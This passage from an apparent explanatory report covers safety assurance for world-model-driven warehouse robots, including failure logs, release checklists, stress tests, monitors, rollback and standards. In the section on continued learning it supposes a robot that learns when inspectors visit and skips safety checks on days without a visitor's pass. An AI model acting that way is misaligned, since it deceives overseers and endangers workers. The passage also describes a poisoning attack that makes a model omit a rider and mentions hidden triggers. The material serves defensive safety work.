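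The log must record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when needed. They show that a log that counts failures without separating these two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. They also point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary.

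### Why simulated trips don't count

Running 3,000 trips inside the learned model would avoid the cost of real trials, but it would only estimate the collision rate under P̂, the model's own probabilities. More simulated trips would make that estimate more precise without bringing P̂ closer to the real probabilities. If the model never predicts a person in the doorway, even three million simulated trips will include no collisions with one.

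The problem is worse if the robot also trained in that model. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that understates how easily a car skids in the rain. A car that trains in it may learn to drive too fast and still score well when developers test it in the same model. They argue that policy should set how much real-world testing a system needs, however well it does in simulation.

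Simulated trips are still useful for finding faults. If the robot hits someone in the model, engineers can stage the same situation in a controlled area and see whether the collision happens there too. A simulator that other people built from different data gives better evidence than the robot's own model, but it also needs checking against real trips.

### Parmar's checklist

A developer might prefer a ready-made list of release limits, and Parmar provides one. The table gives its main numerical limits and tests.

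| Area | Limit | Grounds for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed inputs | Amplification below 5 at step 10, and less than 5% loss of normal performance | Parmar measured amplification but did not derive the limit from the results |
| Backdoors | None detected, and data records kept for at least two years | None given, and the result depends on the detector |
| Uncertain rollouts | Fewer than 1% pass the uncertainty threshold without human review | None given, and developers choose the threshold |
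| Broken constraints | Below 0.1% in safety-critical uses | None given, and the unit is missing |
| Reward predictor | More than 80% of its attribution on causes of reward | None given |
| Behaviour under evaluation | No detected switching | None given, and a weak test would detect nothing |
| Privacy and copying | Privacy parameter of at most 8, fewer than 1,000 queries an hour per user, image reconstructions below 0.1 in similarity, copies below 60% of the original's accuracy | Parmar cites research on such attacks but does not derive the limits |
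| Operators | Calibration error below 0.10, and confirmation of every irreversible action | None given for the number |

The other items are procedural, such as a signed-off threat analysis, a published description of the model and a yearly reassessment. Parmar calls the limits "indicative starting points" rather than certified standards.

Some of these limits are too loose for the warehouse. An operator who thinks the doorway is completely safe is off by only 0.02, well within the permitted calibration error of 0.10. The reward predictor could pass with almost 20% of its attribution on whether an inspector is present. Parmar also reports that attackers can copy a model with about 80% fidelity using a few thousand queries, which take a few hours at the permitted rate.

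The limit on broken constraints is the easiest to test properly. Once engineers choose what counts as one trial, such as a single trip, the test requires the 2,995 trials calculated above.

### Reading a stress test

Parmar's experiment shows why engineers should look closely at what a stress test measures. Parmar applied a small worst-case disturbance to the first observation that a recurrent network received, left later observations unchanged, and measured how far the latent state moved over 30 steps. For comparison, a network without memory received a fresh disturbance at each step. The amplification at step *k* is

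Aₖ = (change in the recurrent network) / (change in the network without memory)

In a toy recurrent network, amplification was 2.26 at step 1, 1.01 at step 2 and 0.000126 at step 10. In a stochastic version, it was 0.65 at step 1. In a debugging checkpoint of DreamerV3 that received artificial observations, it was 0.026.

The figure of 2.26, which would mean that a world model more than doubles the effect of an attack, comes from a network with small random weights, and the paper mentions no training before the measurement. Such a network quickly loses information about its inputs. A trained model has learned to retain some information, so a false belief that the doorway is empty might last much longer. The other two results are below 1, and the largest of the three is 87 times the smallest. Parmar warns against applying the toy result to full-scale models.

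The disturbance's effect on the toy network doesn't meet the paper's definition of persistent, which requires amplification far above 1 after the first step. The disturbance also changed total reward over 30 steps by less than 0.2%. The checklist's limit of 5 at step 10 is about 40,000 times the toy network's result, so the network would have passed without any protection. Extra training on disturbed inputs did lower its amplification at step 1 from 2.26 to 0.92. A more useful test for the warehouse would disturb the camera image and count how often the robot switches to the dangerous aisle.

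The paper's references also have problems. Parmar credits a study of disturbed observations to Huang and colleagues, but the reference list names Gu and colleagues. Three entries give the author as "Anonymous", including the study of value hallucination by Aminmansour and colleagues. Parmar says researchers have observed evaluation-conditioned behaviour in reinforcement learning, but the title of the paper cited for this is about deception in legislation. Parmar says elsewhere that nobody has directly demonstrated deceptive alignment in frontier world models.

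### Data provenance and poisoning

An attacker who can alter the training data may be able to make a world model wrong about only one chosen situation. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which the attacker added a rider to the start of a driving video but left the following frames unchanged, so the rider vanished. The model learned to leave a visible object out of its predictions. Engineers who check images one at a time could miss this, so they should also check that people and objects persist from one frame to the next.

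Wang and colleagues recommend recording each training item's source, how it was collected, any later changes, its labels and which model versions were trained on it. These records let engineers find and remove the affected items after an attack, though they don't prevent one. New experience should stay in a separate buffer until it passes checks of its source and timing.

Deleting everything unusual would also remove real events, such as a person stepping out of the doorway. Wang and colleagues advise keeping rare events that are physically plausible and isolating items whose origin or timing nobody can verify. Authentic data can still be incomplete or out of date.

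A developer who starts from someone else's model also inherits its training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend treating downloaded models and add-ons as part of the supply chain, since good performance on normal tasks can't rule out a hidden trigger. They found no reusable benchmark for threats at the training stage.

### Alarms, fallback and human confirmation

After release, engineers can compare each prediction with what happens. The residual at time *t* is

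eₜ = ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖

where ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted next state and sₜ₊₁ is the observed one. A large residual may come from a bad model, a dirty lens, a changed warehouse or an attack. A small one doesn't prove that the robot is safe, since the residual only covers what has already happened. Uncertainty alarms can act earlier, before the robot carries out a plan, but they may stay silent if all the predictors in an ensemble make the same mistake.

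Each alarm needs a response, such as looking again, slowing down, switching to a backup controller or stopping, and must come early enough for that response to work. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres per second, 3 metres from a person, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Braking takes 1 metre, which leaves 2 metres, or one second, before the brakes must engage. If the monitor takes 0.7 seconds to raise the alarm and the brakes then take 0.4 seconds to engage, the robot hits the person even though the alarm was correct. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the two delays separately.

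A monitor that checks ten times a second and is wrong on 0.1% of checks raises 36 false alarms an hour, and operators will probably start to ignore the monitor. The fallback should use different sensors from the planner where possible, and engineers must test it from the positions from which it will have to take over.

For irreversible actions, such as pushing a jammed pallet off a high shelf, the robot can wait for a person to confirm. This doesn't work at the doorway, where there is no time to ask. Srivastava notes that a reviewer needs enough information, time, skill, authority and independence to refuse, and that reviewers may treat approval as a formality. Parmar adds that people tend to trust a detailed simulation of the future more than it deserves. Engineers could show the reviewer several possible outcomes instead of one convincing video. They could also occasionally insert a plan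 that the reviewer should reject, since a record of 100% confirmation is not evidence that anyone checked the plans.

### Tracing a failure to its first cause

If a robot hits someone, engineers need to know what to repair. Wang and colleagues divide the system into six stages and attribute a failure to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety went wrong. They count the problems that follow from it as consequences.

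| Stage | Possible first fault | Where engineers would look |
|---|---|---|
| Data and observations | No training trip included a person in the doorway | Training records |
| State and memory | The camera saw the lamp, but the latent state lost it | Probes and tests that change the lamp |
| Dynamics and imagination | The latent state included the lamp, but the model predicted a clear aisle | Saved rollouts |
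| Evaluation and planning | The model predicted the person, but the planner ignored the risk | Saved plan scores |
| Action and control | The planner chose to brake, but the brakes responded late | Commands and wheel speeds |
| Feedback and update | The log recorded the wrong action, and the model learned from it | Proposed and executed actions |

The last fault can easily occur when a shield is working well. Suppose the planner proposes to pass the doorway at full speed, the shield slows the robot, and the robot stops in time when someone steps out. If the log stores the proposed action with the safe outcome, the next model learns that full speed is safe. The log must therefore store both the proposed action and the shield's replacement, and mark which one the robot carried out.

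Zhang and colleagues recommend a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) adds the versions of the model and simulator, the decisions of safety layers and any human interventions. Without such records, it may be impossible to tell which of several causes led to a collision, and Wang and colleagues advise leaving the cause unresolved instead of blaming the world model by default.

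### Updates and rollback

A repaired model is a new version, so the release claim no longer describes the system in use. A new encoder can invalidate old probes and uncertainty estimates, and a new cost function can change which plan ranks first. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence it affects. Nobody has yet validated this method in practice.

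Wang and colleagues' recommendations for updates amount to a sequence of steps:

1. Engineers fix the exact versions of all components and set the pass marks before seeing any results.
2. They compare the old and new systems on a fixed set of old scenarios and on newly discovered hazards.
3. The new system runs in the background without controlling the robot, or controls only a small part of the operation.
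4. If interventions or prediction errors rise, engineers stop the learning, restrict where the robot may go or restore the old version.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which deals with software agents, recommends turning every real failure into a permanent test case and never dropping a failing case just to approve a release. A case passes only if the agent succeeds in all of three to five trials. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five trials in a row. These tests can catch old faults that return, but they can't replace the large trial, since five successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

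Frequent updates make the large trial hard to finish. A robot that makes 100 trips a day and updates every week completes 700 trips with each version. Even if none ends in a collision, those trips support an upper bound of only 0.43% on the collision rate. Salako and Muhammad mention statistical methods that carry over evidence from earlier versions, but these depend on further assumptions, such as that the change was an improvement. Engineers can also update less often, or keep the doorway speed limit outside the part that learns.

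Continued learning can make the robot forget. If it takes only the long aisle for months, its replay buffer may lose the last records of trips down the short one. The model may then become worse at predicting the doorway even while its average error falls.

Learning can also make the robot better at predicting its overseers. At first, it may do every safety check because it hasn't learned that a visitor's pass at reception can mean an inspection. But it still sees inspectors arrive, about three times a month and always on days with a pass. If passes and inspections were unrelated, the chance of all three falling on such days would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. A month of data may therefore be enough for the robot to learn the connection and start skipping checks on days without a pass.

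The new model would probably clear an ordinary update test, because its inspection forecasts have improved and collisions may not have increased. Repeating the paired test, with and without a pass, would reveal the change.

Rollback may fix this only briefly. If engineers restore the old network but keep the replay buffer, the robot can learn the same connection again, so they have to decide which data, memories and settings to restore along with the network. Wang and colleagues count a rollback as successful only if the whole trusted combination is back in place and passes a short test before a deadline.

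### Missing benchmarks and existing rules

Zhang and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in July 2026, conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Older video benchmarks measure whether scenes look good and move smoothly. Newer ones test physical common sense or usefulness for robots, but a model can score well on them and still reason poorly about physics. Zhang and colleagues call for publicly funded tests of whether the physics is correct, whether skills transfer to the real world and whether the system fails safely in rare events. HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs, a company that builds world models.

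Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that safety assurance depends on operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty, causal relationships and rules about acceptable behaviour, which world models often don't represent. For example, a model may learn from past data that collisions are more common in poor visibility. Engineers also need to know how the risk changes if visibility gets worse during a trip, which that correlation may not show.

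Liu, Chen and colleagues note that no public benchmark measures how often a safety checker predicts that an action is safe when it is not. To measure this, developers would have to record the predicted risk, the checker's decision and the real outcome for the same action. Wang and colleagues add that benchmarks rarely test a system across several updates or check whether repaired faults stay repaired.

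World models are still subject to the rules for the products that contain them. Zhang and colleagues point to existing regimes for autonomous vehicles, medical devices and industrial robots, and recommend that physical-safety regimes continue to require rigorous field tests. Salako and Muhammad list several standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as those caused by an inadequate sensor or prediction. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI, and UL 4600 helps developers organise their safety evidence. These technical standards are not laws, and neither is the Stanford Law School framework.

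The European Union's AI Act will require conformity assessments, data governance and human oversight for high-risk systems. Parmar's checklist (April 2026) includes the conformity assessment. An amendment has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
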